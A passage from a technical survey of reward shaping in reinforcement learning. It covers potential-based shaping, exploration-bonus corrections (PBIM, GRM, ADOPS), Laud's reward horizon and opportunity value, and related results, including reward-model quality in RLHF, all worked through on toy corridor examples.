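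The case is weaker still when the potential comes from the learner's own estimates. Suppose a Q-learner uses its highest Q-value in each state as that state's potential. In state 2 of the corridor, the shaped reward for stepping to the goal is then 1 minus the learner's current estimate for that step, so the estimate can settle only at 0.5. The highest Q-value in each of the other states can also settle only at half its native value, and the actions are then in the right order.

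This only describes where the learner ends up if its estimates converge. The original theorem compares two fixed tasks, so any method that solves the shaped task also solves the native one. Here the shaped task changes with every correction, and each change affects the next correction, so the telescoping sum can't prove that the estimates converge.

### Several learners

When several learners share an environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Theorists therefore look at Nash equilibria, sets of policies in which no learner can do better by changing only its own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. Each learner can have its own reward and potential, as long as every potential is zero in terminal states.

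The result follows from the case of a single learner. If the other players keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP. Shaping then adds the same constant to the return of each of its policies, so a change of policy that didn't increase its return before still doesn't. Lu and colleagues also proved the converse, that shaping rewards of any other form may change the equilibrium in some game. Devlin and Kudenko independently proved that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria.

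Terminal states cause the same problem here. In Grześ's example, two players each choose an action on each of two steps. The first player's opening move leads either to a safe branch worth 9 or to a risky one. On the risky branch, the players get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. The equilibria lead to the outcomes worth 10 and 9. If the game stops after two steps and the −10 state has a large enough potential, shaping adds an equilibrium in which both players aim for that state.

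Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the set of equilibria. The equilibrium the players reach depends on how they learn, so shaping can lead them to the outcome worth 9 instead of the one worth 10, or the reverse.

### Paying back a novelty bonus

Many of the rewards that people add in practice are not differences of potentials. The most common are bonuses for exploration, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. In random network distillation (RND), for example, one neural network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the prediction error serves as the bonus.

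Such bonuses can change the best policy. In the "noisy TV" problem, a learner with a bonus for unpredictable observations stays in front of a screen that shows random images. The bonus also depends on everything the learner has seen so far, so no fixed function of the state can reproduce it.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues convert these bonuses into a safe form with a method they call potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. The learner receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual until the last step of the episode. On that step, instead of a bonus, it pays all the earlier ones back. Because the payment comes later and so counts for less, the method has to enlarge it. In an episode of N steps, the charge on the last step is

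F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ.

After discounting, the bonuses and the later deduction add up to zero. In the middle of an episode, the learner can no longer change the part of the deduction that offsets its past bonuses, and the deduction will also cancel any new bonus. The current action therefore affects only the native return, and the set of optimal policies stays the same.

This argument assumes that the task is divided into episodes and that a bonus never depends on actions the learner takes after receiving it. Forbes and colleagues point out that most exploration bonuses meet the second condition. An exception is empowerment, which rewards a learner for being in states where its future actions have a large influence.

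A bonus that always cancels can still affect learning, because the learner doesn't know at first that the bonus will be deducted later. It follows the bonuses for a while and discovers only gradually that they add nothing overall. The long delay before the deduction makes this discovery harder, which Forbes and colleagues regard as an advantage. It also makes states near the end of an episode falsely appear bad. In a normalised version of PBIM, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each one, so that the typical bonus and the typical final deduction are both close to zero.

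*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalises the method to subtract bonuses on any schedule, not only at the end of the episode. In this version, called generalized reward matching (GRM), a matching function sets what share of each bonus to subtract at each later step. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and none can be subtracted before the bonus is given. With a delay of D steps, for instance, GRM subtracts F_t/γᴰ at step t + D, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. PBIM is the case with the longest delay.

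The paper proves that every GRM reward is potential-based in a wider sense that lets potentials depend on the whole history. Its claim that GRM also covers every potential-based reward needs a small correction, because it can hold only when the starting state has zero potential. Under full repayment the shaping rewards add up to zero, whereas with ordinary potentials they add up to −Φ(s₀). This difference is a constant, so it doesn't affect the best policy. The proof assumes that the learner never repays a bonus in full on the step it receives it, but a bonus received on the last step of an episode can't be repaid later.

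To test both methods, Forbes and colleagues used DoorKey, a small grid world in which the learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The native reward is 1 at the goal. The bonus for a square is α divided by the number of visits to it in the present episode. This can make procrastination worthwhile. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step on a square that the learner has visited once brings a bonus of 0.0125, while the delay costs at most 0.005. The results for this setting were:

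| Rewards | Training steps until convergence | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, delay 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

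With a delay of 10, the learner reached the goal in far fewer steps than with the plain bonus, and training took about a fifth as long. But plain PBIM failed completely despite the guarantee. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, so it gives little idea of how much another training run would differ.

With a delay of 1, each bonus is subtracted while the learner is still in the same area. If the learner receives a bonus of 1 on two steps in a row, the second is worth 1 − 1/0.995, or about −0.005, after the subtraction for the first. This slightly penalises the learner for staying in the most novel areas, which are the ones it should explore. In a milder setting, with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, normalised PBIM needed 1.67 million steps, compared with 1.46 million for the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy task the learner may learn that the bonuses are worthless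 before it has solved the task.

They also tried a cliff-walking grid that is small enough to solve without any bonus, to see whether an unhelpful RND bonus would distract the learner. In all ten runs, the learners with a delay of 1 and those without a bonus settled on the optimal 13-step route. Learners with the plain bonus converged slowest and settled on a worse policy.

### Correcting only the harmful part of a bonus

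Cancelling the bonuses becomes unworkable in long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so rare that learners hardly find any without an exploration bonus. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the bonuses have a discount factor of 0.99, so to cancel a bonus of 1 from the first step, PBIM has to subtract around 10¹⁹ on the last. Penalties of this size occurred in training. The learner soon chose to stand still with near certainty on every step, and it never scored a point.

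Their alternative, ADOPS, leaves a bonus alone unless it would change which actions look good. The learner keeps separate estimates of future native rewards and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the learner's current policy on native rewards alone, ADOPS lowers the action's bonus where necessary so that it still looks worse once bonuses are included. If the action is at least as good as the current policy on native rewards, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary so that it doesn't look worse.

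Suppose the current policy is worth 1 in native rewards and 0.5 in bonuses, a total of 1.5. Another action is worth 0.9 in native rewards, but it brings an immediate bonus of 0.3 and later bonuses worth 0.5 after discounting. Its total of 1.7 makes it look better than the current policy. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.1, which brings the total to just under 1.5. If the immediate bonus had been 0.05, the total would have been 1.45, and ADOPS would not have changed it.

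ADOPS thus allows the total bonus to depend on what the learner does, which potential-based methods rule out. For example, if the bonus is a harmless second copy of the native reward, GRM would convert it into a reward that cancels out, discarding most of its information. The ideal form of ADOPS leaves the copy unchanged.

The ideal form requires the native value of the best policy, but knowing that value would already solve the task. The practical form uses the values of the current policy instead, which weakens the guarantee. If the learner currently takes a bad action, the correction ensures only that a better action looks no worse, so the learner may be indifferent between them. Once it takes the better action, the bad one looks strictly worse. The proof must therefore assume that training never settles on a policy when a slightly different one is preferable under every mixture of the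 two. It also assumes accurate estimates of both kinds of value. Under these assumptions, any policy that training settles on is optimal in the native task. The task needn't have episodes, and the bonuses can depend on future actions.

Accurate estimates are hard to obtain in a game where the learner rarely receives a native reward. Forbes, Wang and colleagues therefore also tested ADOPES, a version that introduces the corrections gradually during training. They compared it with PIES, which scales the bonus down to zero by halfway through training, leaving only the native reward from then on.

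All the earlier methods with a guarantee scored lower than the plain RND bonus, although for PIES the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). PIES did well at first, but its scores dropped as the bonus faded and never recovered. Each of the three ADOPS variants did significantly better than PIES over 20 runs. Only ADOPES also did significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038). Because it was one of three variants tested, this is rather weak evidence that ADOPS improves on an unprotected bonus. The evidence that ADOPS avoids the damage done by the earlier methods is much stronger. The experiment measured scores, so it doesn't show whether the best policy in the game remained the best.

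### Potentials over what the learner knows

Lidayan and colleagues object to repayment for another reason. What a learner finds out in one episode is still useful in the next, so a reward for gaining information shouldn't vanish when the episode ends. They define the potential over the learner's whole history h, which includes every state, action and reward so far:

F = γφ(h after the step) − φ(h before the step).

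The potential can then measure knowledge as well as position, for instance by counting how many different states the learner has visited.

The theorem then applies to a different problem, a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), which includes the history in the state and starts from a probability distribution over the tasks the learner might face. A BAMDP policy chooses an action for every possible history, so it amounts to a complete learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping with φ preserves the optimal learning algorithms, which are those with the highest expected return across the possible tasks, including rewards collected while learning. They also prove that no other form of shaping does so in every case.

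An optimal learning algorithm may never find the best policy for the task it actually faces. In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed with a reliable supply of food. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush is better, but going to look uses energy. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily enough, its best choice is to stay on the weed, even if the bush happens to be better.

The result is most useful for meta-learning, in which one program trains another to learn. In one test, an inner learner had ten pulls on two levers, one with a 0.9 probability of paying out and the other with a 0.1 probability. The outer program received a potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever lever had paid out first. This helped it find good learners sooner, and the learners still became optimal. When it received the same count as a plain bonus, it produced learners that kept pulling the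 lever that paid out first, even when that lever was the worse one.

For an ordinary learner in a single task, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result. The potential must be bounded and must never decrease during training. Then, for any ε > 0, after enough training, any policy that is best with shaping has a native return within ε of the best possible. A bounded potential that never falls must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on no policy can gain more than a tiny amount by raising it further. The theorem doesn't give the time this takes.

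A potential that has stopped rising can still have an effect if γ is below 1. At a constant value c, it subtracts (1 − γ)c from the reward on every step. This makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, but if the learner can end an episode early, a positive c encourages it to do so, which is the same effect as the terminal residue in the corridor.

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb out. The native reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tested three ways of rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each. When the distance was a plain bonus, the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When they used a history-based potential, a slightly smoothed version of the greatest distance reached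 so far in training, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping. When they used the current distance as an ordinary potential, the optimal policy stayed the same, but the car learned no faster than without shaping. Lidayan and colleagues suspect that this potential discouraged the car from climbing, because the car lost the reward it had gained each time it rolled back down to gather speed.

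## How prompt feedback speeds learning, even of the wrong behaviour

The Mountain Car learner with an ordinary potential kept its optimal policy but learned no faster than without shaping. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) proposed a theory of how added rewards affect learning speed, and Laud revised it in his thesis a year later. The theory's main idea is that learning is quick when feedback arrives soon after the decision it concerns.

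### The reward horizon

Suppose a learner judges each action by the discounted rewards of the next n steps, assuming it will choose well within those steps and ignoring any later rewards. If n is too small, the action that looks best may be poor for the task as a whole. The reward horizon H is the smallest n that avoids this.

Laud writes V_H(s) for the best expected return over H steps from state s, and Q_H(s,a) for the best one that begins with action a. V and Q are the same quantities for the whole task. A task has a reward horizon of H if

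V_H(s) − Q_H(s,a) ≤ ε implies V(s) − Q(s,a) ≤ 2ε.

An action within ε of the best over H steps is also within 2ε of the best over the whole task. The factor of 2 is only slack, and the full definition also allows a small chance of error.

In the native corridor, H is 3. The goal is three steps from state 0, so both actions total zero over one or two steps. Over three steps, going right is worth 0.81 and going left is still worth zero.

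Discounting puts an upper limit on H, because very distant rewards hardly count. If no reward is larger than 1 and ε is 0.01, a learner can ignore everything after 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 917 steps at γ = 0.99. According to Laud, shaping is meant to bring H well below this limit.

The condition on H has to hold only in a critical region, the set of states that some near-optimal policy can visit from the starting states. In Laud's example, a tennis player doesn't practise returning a smash while facing backwards. In a deterministic task, the critical region can be as small as the states along one good route, however many other states there are.

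### Learning one state at a time

Horizon-Learn is an algorithm that Laud and DeJong designed to exploit a short horizon. It receives H as an input and works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and treat every state as unknown.
2. In a known state, take the action already chosen for it.
3. In an unknown state, try one of the possible H-step policies that still needs samples.
4. When all of them have enough samples, pick the one with the highest average return, keep its first action, and mark the state as known.
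5. Whenever an episode ends, start another. Stop after enough episodes in a row have visited only known states.

In the corridor, with H = 3, there are eight sequences of three moves. From state 0, only right-right-right earns any reward, so the learner keeps "right" and marks state 0 as known. From then on it walks straight to state 1, where it repeats the process, and then to state 2, where it does so again. If the corridor also had a thousand states to the left of the start, and a reset returned the learner to the start after every trial, it would visit at most three of them.

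In a random task, the learner has to try each policy many times. If there are N possible H-step policies, the largest reward is r and the acceptable chance of error is δ, Laud's bound on the number of visits before a state becomes known is

N × (32H²r² / ε²) × ln(N/δ).

With two actions, deterministic moves, r = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 24,000 visits for H = 1 and about 1.17 million for H = 3. In the corridor, eight trials per state are enough. The bound is far higher because it has to cover very noisy rewards, but it shows how much a shorter horizon can reduce the number of visits needed.

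Laud's bound on the total number of episodes depends on these quantities, among others:

| Quantity | How the bound grows |
|---|---|
| Reward horizon H | exponentially |
| Size c of the critical region | as c × (ln c)² |
| Chance p of reaching the rarest state the learner needs | as 1/p |
| Largest reward r | as r² × ln r |
| Total number of states | not at all |

The last row is the most important, since the usual guarantees for reinforcement learning require many visits to every state. The total number of states can still matter indirectly, because in a large random task a good policy may reach some of its states very rarely, which makes 1/p large. Laud reduces this problem by letting the learner skip states that are too rare to affect its average return much.

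Exponential growth in H is also an underestimate for random tasks. Laud counts b^(H−1) × A^H policies of H steps, where A is the number of actions and b is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. This formula counts sequences of actions and outcomes, but a policy must specify an action for every possible outcome. With two actions, three possible outcomes and two steps, there are 2 × 2³ = 16 policies, while the formula gives 12. Over longer horizons, the true number grows much faster than exponentially. The formula is correct for deterministic tasks. In random tasks, a learner that sampled single moves instead of whole policies would need far fewer trials.

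Even exponential growth is often too pessimistic, because many sequences of moves lead to the same states. On a grid where the learner can move in four directions, it can reach 4 squares that are one step away, 8 that are two steps away, and so on. Including the square it starts on, the number within H steps is

1 + 4 × (1 + 2 + … + H) = 2H² + 2H + 1.

For H = 10, this is 221 squares, compared with 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences of moves. Laud notes that a learner could therefore learn such tasks in polynomial time if it collected information about states instead of policies.

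A designer usually doesn't know the horizon H. Laud suggests trying horizons of 1, 2, and so on, which multiplies the bound by at most H. This requires an outside test of whether the resulting policy is acceptable, because a learner with too short a horizon can be just as confident in a bad policy.

### A short horizon for the wrong task

The reward horizon is defined on the shaped task, which is the one the learner trains on. It therefore measures how quickly a learner can master the shaped task, whether or not the same behaviour is good in the native task.

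Suppose the agent receives a reward of 2 for every left move, including at state 0, where moving left leaves it in place. In states 0 and 1, the immediate reward is 2 for going left and 0 for going right. In state 2, it is 2 for going left and 1 for finishing. Comparing immediate rewards is enough to find the best action in every state of the shaped task, so the reward horizon is 1. Moving left forever gives a discounted return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, and no other policy does better.

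Horizon-Learn learns this task even faster than the native one. At state 0 it has only two one-step policies to compare, and it soon settles on going left. It never needs to learn about states 1 and 2, because the best policy in the shaped task never leaves state 0, though that policy's native return is zero.

In the chapter "Inducing a Reward Horizon", Laud writes that "learning quickly and optimizing the native task are often at odds". He explains that a designer can easily create a low horizon by picking any action at random and giving it a very large reward.

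He therefore adds a second definition that compares the shaped task with the native one. A shaping reward *induces* a reward horizon of H if every action within ε of the best over H steps of the shaped task is within 2ε of the best in the native task. The reward for left moves fails this test when ε is small, because going left from state 0 has a native value of 0.729, which is 0.081 less than the 0.81 for going right.

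With ε = 0.05, however, the same reward would pass, because 0.081 is less than 0.1. The native value of going left assumes that the learner goes straight to the goal afterwards, so 0.081 is the loss from a single delay. If the learner goes left forever, it loses this amount on every step, for a discounted total of 0.081 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.81, the whole value of the task. Laud's analysis allows for these losses adding up by requiring much greater accuracy for single actions than for the whole policy. At γ = 0.9, each action must be accurate to about 0.002 for the policy to be within 0.1 of the best.

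### A faithful reward that slows learning

A shaping reward can also fail in the opposite way. For example, each state's potential could be the negative of its optimal native value, Φ = −V*. States 0, 1 and 2 then have potentials of −0.81, −0.9 and −1, and the goal keeps a potential of zero. A designer could make a similar mistake by using the distance to the goal as a potential and forgetting the minus sign.

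The theorem on potentials still applies, so going straight to the goal remains optimal. But the first rewards favour going left in two of the three states:

| State | First reward: right | First reward: left | Optimal Q-value: right | Optimal Q-value: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.171 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 1.81 |

If a greedy Q-learner starts with all its estimates at zero and its first move is left, its estimate for left rises above zero. Its estimate for right stays at zero because it hasn't tried that move, so it keeps choosing left. The estimate for left climbs towards 0.81, and the learner never leaves the start.

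Some random exploration would eventually free the learner, but this can take a long time. Suppose it has learned to prefer left in states 0 and 1, where it steps right only one time in twenty, and it picks at random in state 2. Until these preferences change, it needs 822 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 12 if it chose at random in every state.

The reward horizon doesn't reflect this damage. It is 3 with or without the potential, since three steps of lookahead reveal the goal in both cases. Over three steps from state 0, going right is worth 1.62 with the potential, while the best plan that begins by going left is worth only 0.22, so Horizon-Learn with H = 3 would have no trouble. But a learner that looks only one step ahead from state 0 gets the wrong answer with this potential, whereas it gets no information in the native task.

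The two corridor examples show that learning speed and faithfulness to the task are independent. Rewarding left moves makes a useless policy easy to learn, while the potential −V* preserves the right policy but makes it hard for a common kind of learner to find.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model replaces the unknown true reward instead of adding to it. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly.

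An accurate reward model can still train a language model slowly if it gives the likely answers similar scores. Suppose a language model nearly always gives one of two answers, and the reward model correctly ranks them but scores them at 0.50 and 0.51. Training on these scores will change the language model very little at each step. Razin and colleagues prove that if the variance of the scores across likely answers is v, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3) as v shrinks. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant would raise the variance, but developers normally rescale the scores, which would undo the change. Even after rescaling, the scores of two likely answers can remain close together if a rare answer has a very different score.

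Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and a reward model scores one excellent answer far above the others but ranks the other 99 in exactly the wrong order. Its accuracy is only 2%, yet it can quickly steer the language model to the excellent answer. The proof uses a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every answer, and it assumes exact calculations of how each change affects the score, whereas real training relies on samples. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found the same pattern, and a substitute reward sometimes worked better than the true one.

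### Gaps between actions

Later theories measure speed in other ways, but none guarantees that a given shaping reward will help an ordinary deep reinforcement learning program find the best native policy sooner. Some analyse one learner, and others need information close to the solution. Bahrpeyma similarly argues that existing guarantees for shaping concern its safety and do not establish that it helps.

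Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for rewards that teach a chosen policy quickly. They generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid world and found around 5,000 that made the chosen policy optimal. Over 10,000 steps, Q-learners trained on these functions differed greatly in how often they preferred the correct action.

Two quantities helped explain the differences. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. With a larger gap, a learner can make bigger errors in its estimates and still choose correctly. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor at which the reward still favours the chosen policy. If it is low, even a learner that gives little weight to future rewards would choose well.

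Potential-based shaping can change the subjective discount, though not the action gap at the task's own discount factor. In the native corridor, going right is best for any discount factor above zero. With the potential −V*, going right is best only for discount factors above about 0.23.

Sowerby and colleagues wrote a program that searches for rewards with large action gaps and a low subjective discount. They tested its results on a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end. The action gap was 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 for every step. Learning was much faster with the penalty.

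The action gap can't fully explain this result. At the chain's discount factor of 0.95, the return with the penalty is always 20 times the return with the goal reward, minus 20, so the penalty increases the gap only by rescaling all returns. Because every step is penalised, starting estimates of zero are also optimistic, which encourages the learner to explore. Sowerby and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner with estimates starting at zero can need exponential time with the goal reward, while with penalties the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states.

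They also placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain. Q-learning was slower than without subgoal rewards when every subgoal had the same reward, slightly above the ordinary step penalty, but faster when the rewards increased towards the goal. A separate reward for every state helped only when they chose the values carefully, and one set of values with an action gap near zero did much worse. Their program needs the target policy in advance to construct good rewards, so it can be used to study which rewards speed learning but can't help a designer who doesn't yet know the solution.

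### Looking ahead with random play

The reward horizon ignores everything after H steps, but real learners can also learn from later rewards. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) develops a measure that includes them. In a deterministic task, its algorithm tries every sequence of k actions from the current state m times, each time acting at random afterwards until the episode ends. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and moves on to the next state.

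With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For example, with four actions, k = 1 and m = 64 give an effective horizon of 1 + 3 = 4.

In the native corridor, k = 1 is enough to rank the actions, although the reward horizon is 3. If the learner acts at random after its first step, going right from state 0 is worth about 0.47 and going left about 0.39. Ranking actions by random play also works well when rewards are delayed. Suppose a task counts 1 for every good action but gives the whole sum at the end of the episode. The reward horizon is then the length of the episode, but the effective horizon stays short because a good first action still raises the average total.

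Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 155 deterministic tasks, including Atari games and grid worlds. In about two thirds of them, the best action was always the one that worked best when followed by random play. They also compared predicted training times with those of PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The rank correlation was 0.81 for predictions based on the effective horizon and 0.69 for those based on a measure that, much like Laud's, ignores rewards after a fixed number of steps.

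The evidence on shaping is weaker. One test used the effective horizon to predict how much shaping would change the training time in 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds. For PPO, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the measure with a fixed window. For DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.70 for the fixed-window measure. The effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change at all was off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9.

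A correct potential-based reward shouldn't change the effective horizon. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, all the average returns from a state shift by the same amount, so the algorithm makes the same choices. Any predicted changes must come from shaping rewards that don't meet this condition, or from the approximations used to calculate the effective horizon. For the same reason, a potential can't help a learner that compares actions only by complete returns from the same state. It can help Q-learning because Q-learning updates its estimates after every step, before the later shaping rewards cancel the earlier ones.

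### Using estimates to limit exploration

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that prior knowledge can reduce the experience needed to learn, but they don't add it to the reward. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that records where each action leads and uses these records to plan. It adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so its value estimates are deliberately too high. This keeps it from overlooking a good action, but in the worst case it must visit every state.

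Gupta and colleagues assume that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's optimal value and knows a factor β such that the optimal value never exceeds βṼ. The algorithm scales its exploration bonuses to Ṽ and caps its own value estimates at βṼ.

Suppose one route from the start is worth 0.8 and another leads into a large maze. If the estimate for the first state of the maze is 0.4 and β is 1.5, the maze can't be worth more than 0.6. After a few visits the learner stops going there, so it never has to explore the rest. With β = 2.5 the limit would be 1, and the learner would have to keep exploring the maze.

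The bound concerns regret, the total return the learner loses during training by not following the best policy from the start. Its leading term grows with the square root of the number of states the estimates can't rule out. If they rule out all but 100 of 10,000 states, this term shrinks by a factor of ten. In simulated mazes, the benefit was much larger when half the maze led away from the goal than in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by randomly distorting the true optimal values, so the simulations don't show how easily a designer could obtain such estimates.

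This method preserves the optimal policy only if the limits are correct. If the designer sets the limit for the best route too low, the learner may abandon that route for good. A potential never changes the optimal policy, however wrong it is. Gupta and colleagues give up that guarantee in exchange for one on learning speed.

Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, use recorded data to learn the upper and lower limits for each state. These limits hold with high probability. The regret bound depends on the largest distance between the two limits and on the overall range of values. More data brings the limits closer together but can't reduce the overall range. The proof requires the policy that collected the data to have a positive chance of visiting every state, which is a strong condition in a large task.

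In tests on small random tasks, regret fell as the amount of recorded data grew, but a learner that added the same data to its own records did even better. The limits are therefore most useful when the learner can't have the data, for instance for privacy reasons.

Other results describe how errors in the prior knowledge affect speed. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (2021) assumes that a learner receives predictions of the optimal Q-values. If these predictions meet certain accuracy conditions, the learner's regret depends on the number of state-action pairs with misleading predictions rather than the total number of pairs. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* gives a bound for potentials derived from recorded data. One term in the bound grows with the square of the largest potential and shrinks as the action gap grows, so exaggerated potentials weaken the guarantee.

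All of these methods need someone to supply useful information before training starts. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) considers a learner that has to create its own shaping rewards from experience. In a chain whose size is given by two numbers, n₁ and n₂, learning from the native reward alone takes at least 2ⁿ¹ − 1 attempts on average. An exploration bonus reduces this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and combining the bonus with learned shaping rewards reduces it to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. With n₁ = n₂ = 10, the three figures are 1,023, 220 and 22. The learner still needs the exploration bonus to reach its first success, because learned shaping rewards can't help before then.

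### Shortening the horizon directly

A good potential can give a learner all the information it needs to choose well by looking only one step ahead. But Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) point out in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based rewards do "not necessarily lead to faster learning", because an algorithm that still uses the original discount factor keeps exploring to learn about the distant future, even when the potential makes this unnecessary.

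Their method therefore reduces the discount factor from γ to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1. To make up for the lost future rewards, it adds (1 − λ)γh(s′) to each reward, where h(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, s′. Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the learner considers only the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state.

If h = V* in the corridor, even λ = 0 gives the right choices. In state 0, going right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and going left scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. But if h = −V*, the two scores become −0.81 and −0.729, and the learner goes left. As a potential, −V* slowed learning without changing the optimal policy, but with the shorter horizon it changes that policy as well.

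The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it ranks the states well. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with a chain of ten states, where going left soon earns a small reward and going right brings an early penalty but is better in the long run. They tried the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted policy as estimates. The random policy earned less than the short-sighted one, but its values rose and fell in much the same places as the optimal values. With the random policy's values as h, the learner found the best policy even at λ = 0.5, but it did not find it with the short-sighted policy's values.

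Rewards for subgoals can involve a similar compromise. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) shows that they can greatly reduce the number of rounds of updates a program needs before its value estimates lead to the goal. If all routes pass through the same subgoals in the same order, the program also finds the shortest path. Otherwise, it may go to the nearest subgoal each time and take a detour. In one example, one or two rounds were enough to reach the goal by such a detour, but finding the shortest path took more rounds and suitably chosen rewards.

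Cheng and colleagues avoid a permanent loss by raising λ during training. At first, the learner relies heavily on h and solves a task with a short horizon. As λ approaches 1, the added reward disappears and the discount factor returns to γ, so the learner eventually trains on the native task.

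## Opportunity value, a reward that is both fast and faithful

Cheng and colleagues let the shaped task's best policy differ from the native one for a while in exchange for a shorter horizon. Laud had earlier found a shaping reward that avoids this trade. It keeps the native task's optimal policies and brings the reward horizon, the number of steps a learner must look ahead, down to one. He calls it opportunity value. For a move from s to s′ it is

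γV*(s′) − V*(s),

where V*(s) is the best expected native return from state s. The native reward counts what the move itself brings, and the opportunity value counts how much the move improves or worsens the learner's prospects.

Opportunity value is potential-based shaping with Φ = V*, so the theorem on potentials guarantees that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues suggested V* as a potential in 1999 because it makes the optimal value of every state in the shaped task zero. Laud later worked out how this choice affects the horizon.

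### Why one step is enough

Suppose a learner follows a route of n steps from s₀ to s_n. The opportunity values telescope, so the discounted total of native and shaping rewards is

[R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(s_n)] − V*(s₀).

The bracket is the native return for following this route and acting optimally afterwards. The last term is the same for every route from s₀. The total therefore ranks routes by their native worth, even if they are only one step long. For a single action the expected total is

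Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. An action within ε of the best after one step is also within ε of the best in the native task, so the reward horizon is 1.

In the corridor, where V* is zero at the goal, the total rewards are:

| State | V* | Total reward: right | Total reward: left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.171 |
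| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.190 |

Entering the goal brings the native reward of 1, but the opportunity value of that step is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, so the total is 0. A greedy Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero needs only one bad experience in each state to learn to go right, because trying left pushes the estimate for left below zero while the estimate for right stays at zero. It reaches the goal within eight steps on its first trip and in three steps on every later one.

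In a random environment, the best moves earn zero only on average. In the grid world where Ng and colleagues tested their potentials, each square of progress was worth about 1.25 and each step had a reward of −1. Away from the edges, the best moves led to progress nine times out of ten, for a total reward of 0.25, and set the learner back one time in ten, for a total of −2.25. So the learner has to try a move several times before it can judge how good the move is.

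Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) derived the same one-step formula in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* and concluded that V* is the optimal potential for learning efficiency. Their proof shows only that the expected immediate reward separates the best actions from the rest. How soon a learner acts on this depends partly on its initial Q-values, so Müller and Kudenko adapt the scale and offset of a potential to those values.

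Laud also defines a scaled version,

F = k[γV*(s′) − V*(s)] + (k − 1)R,

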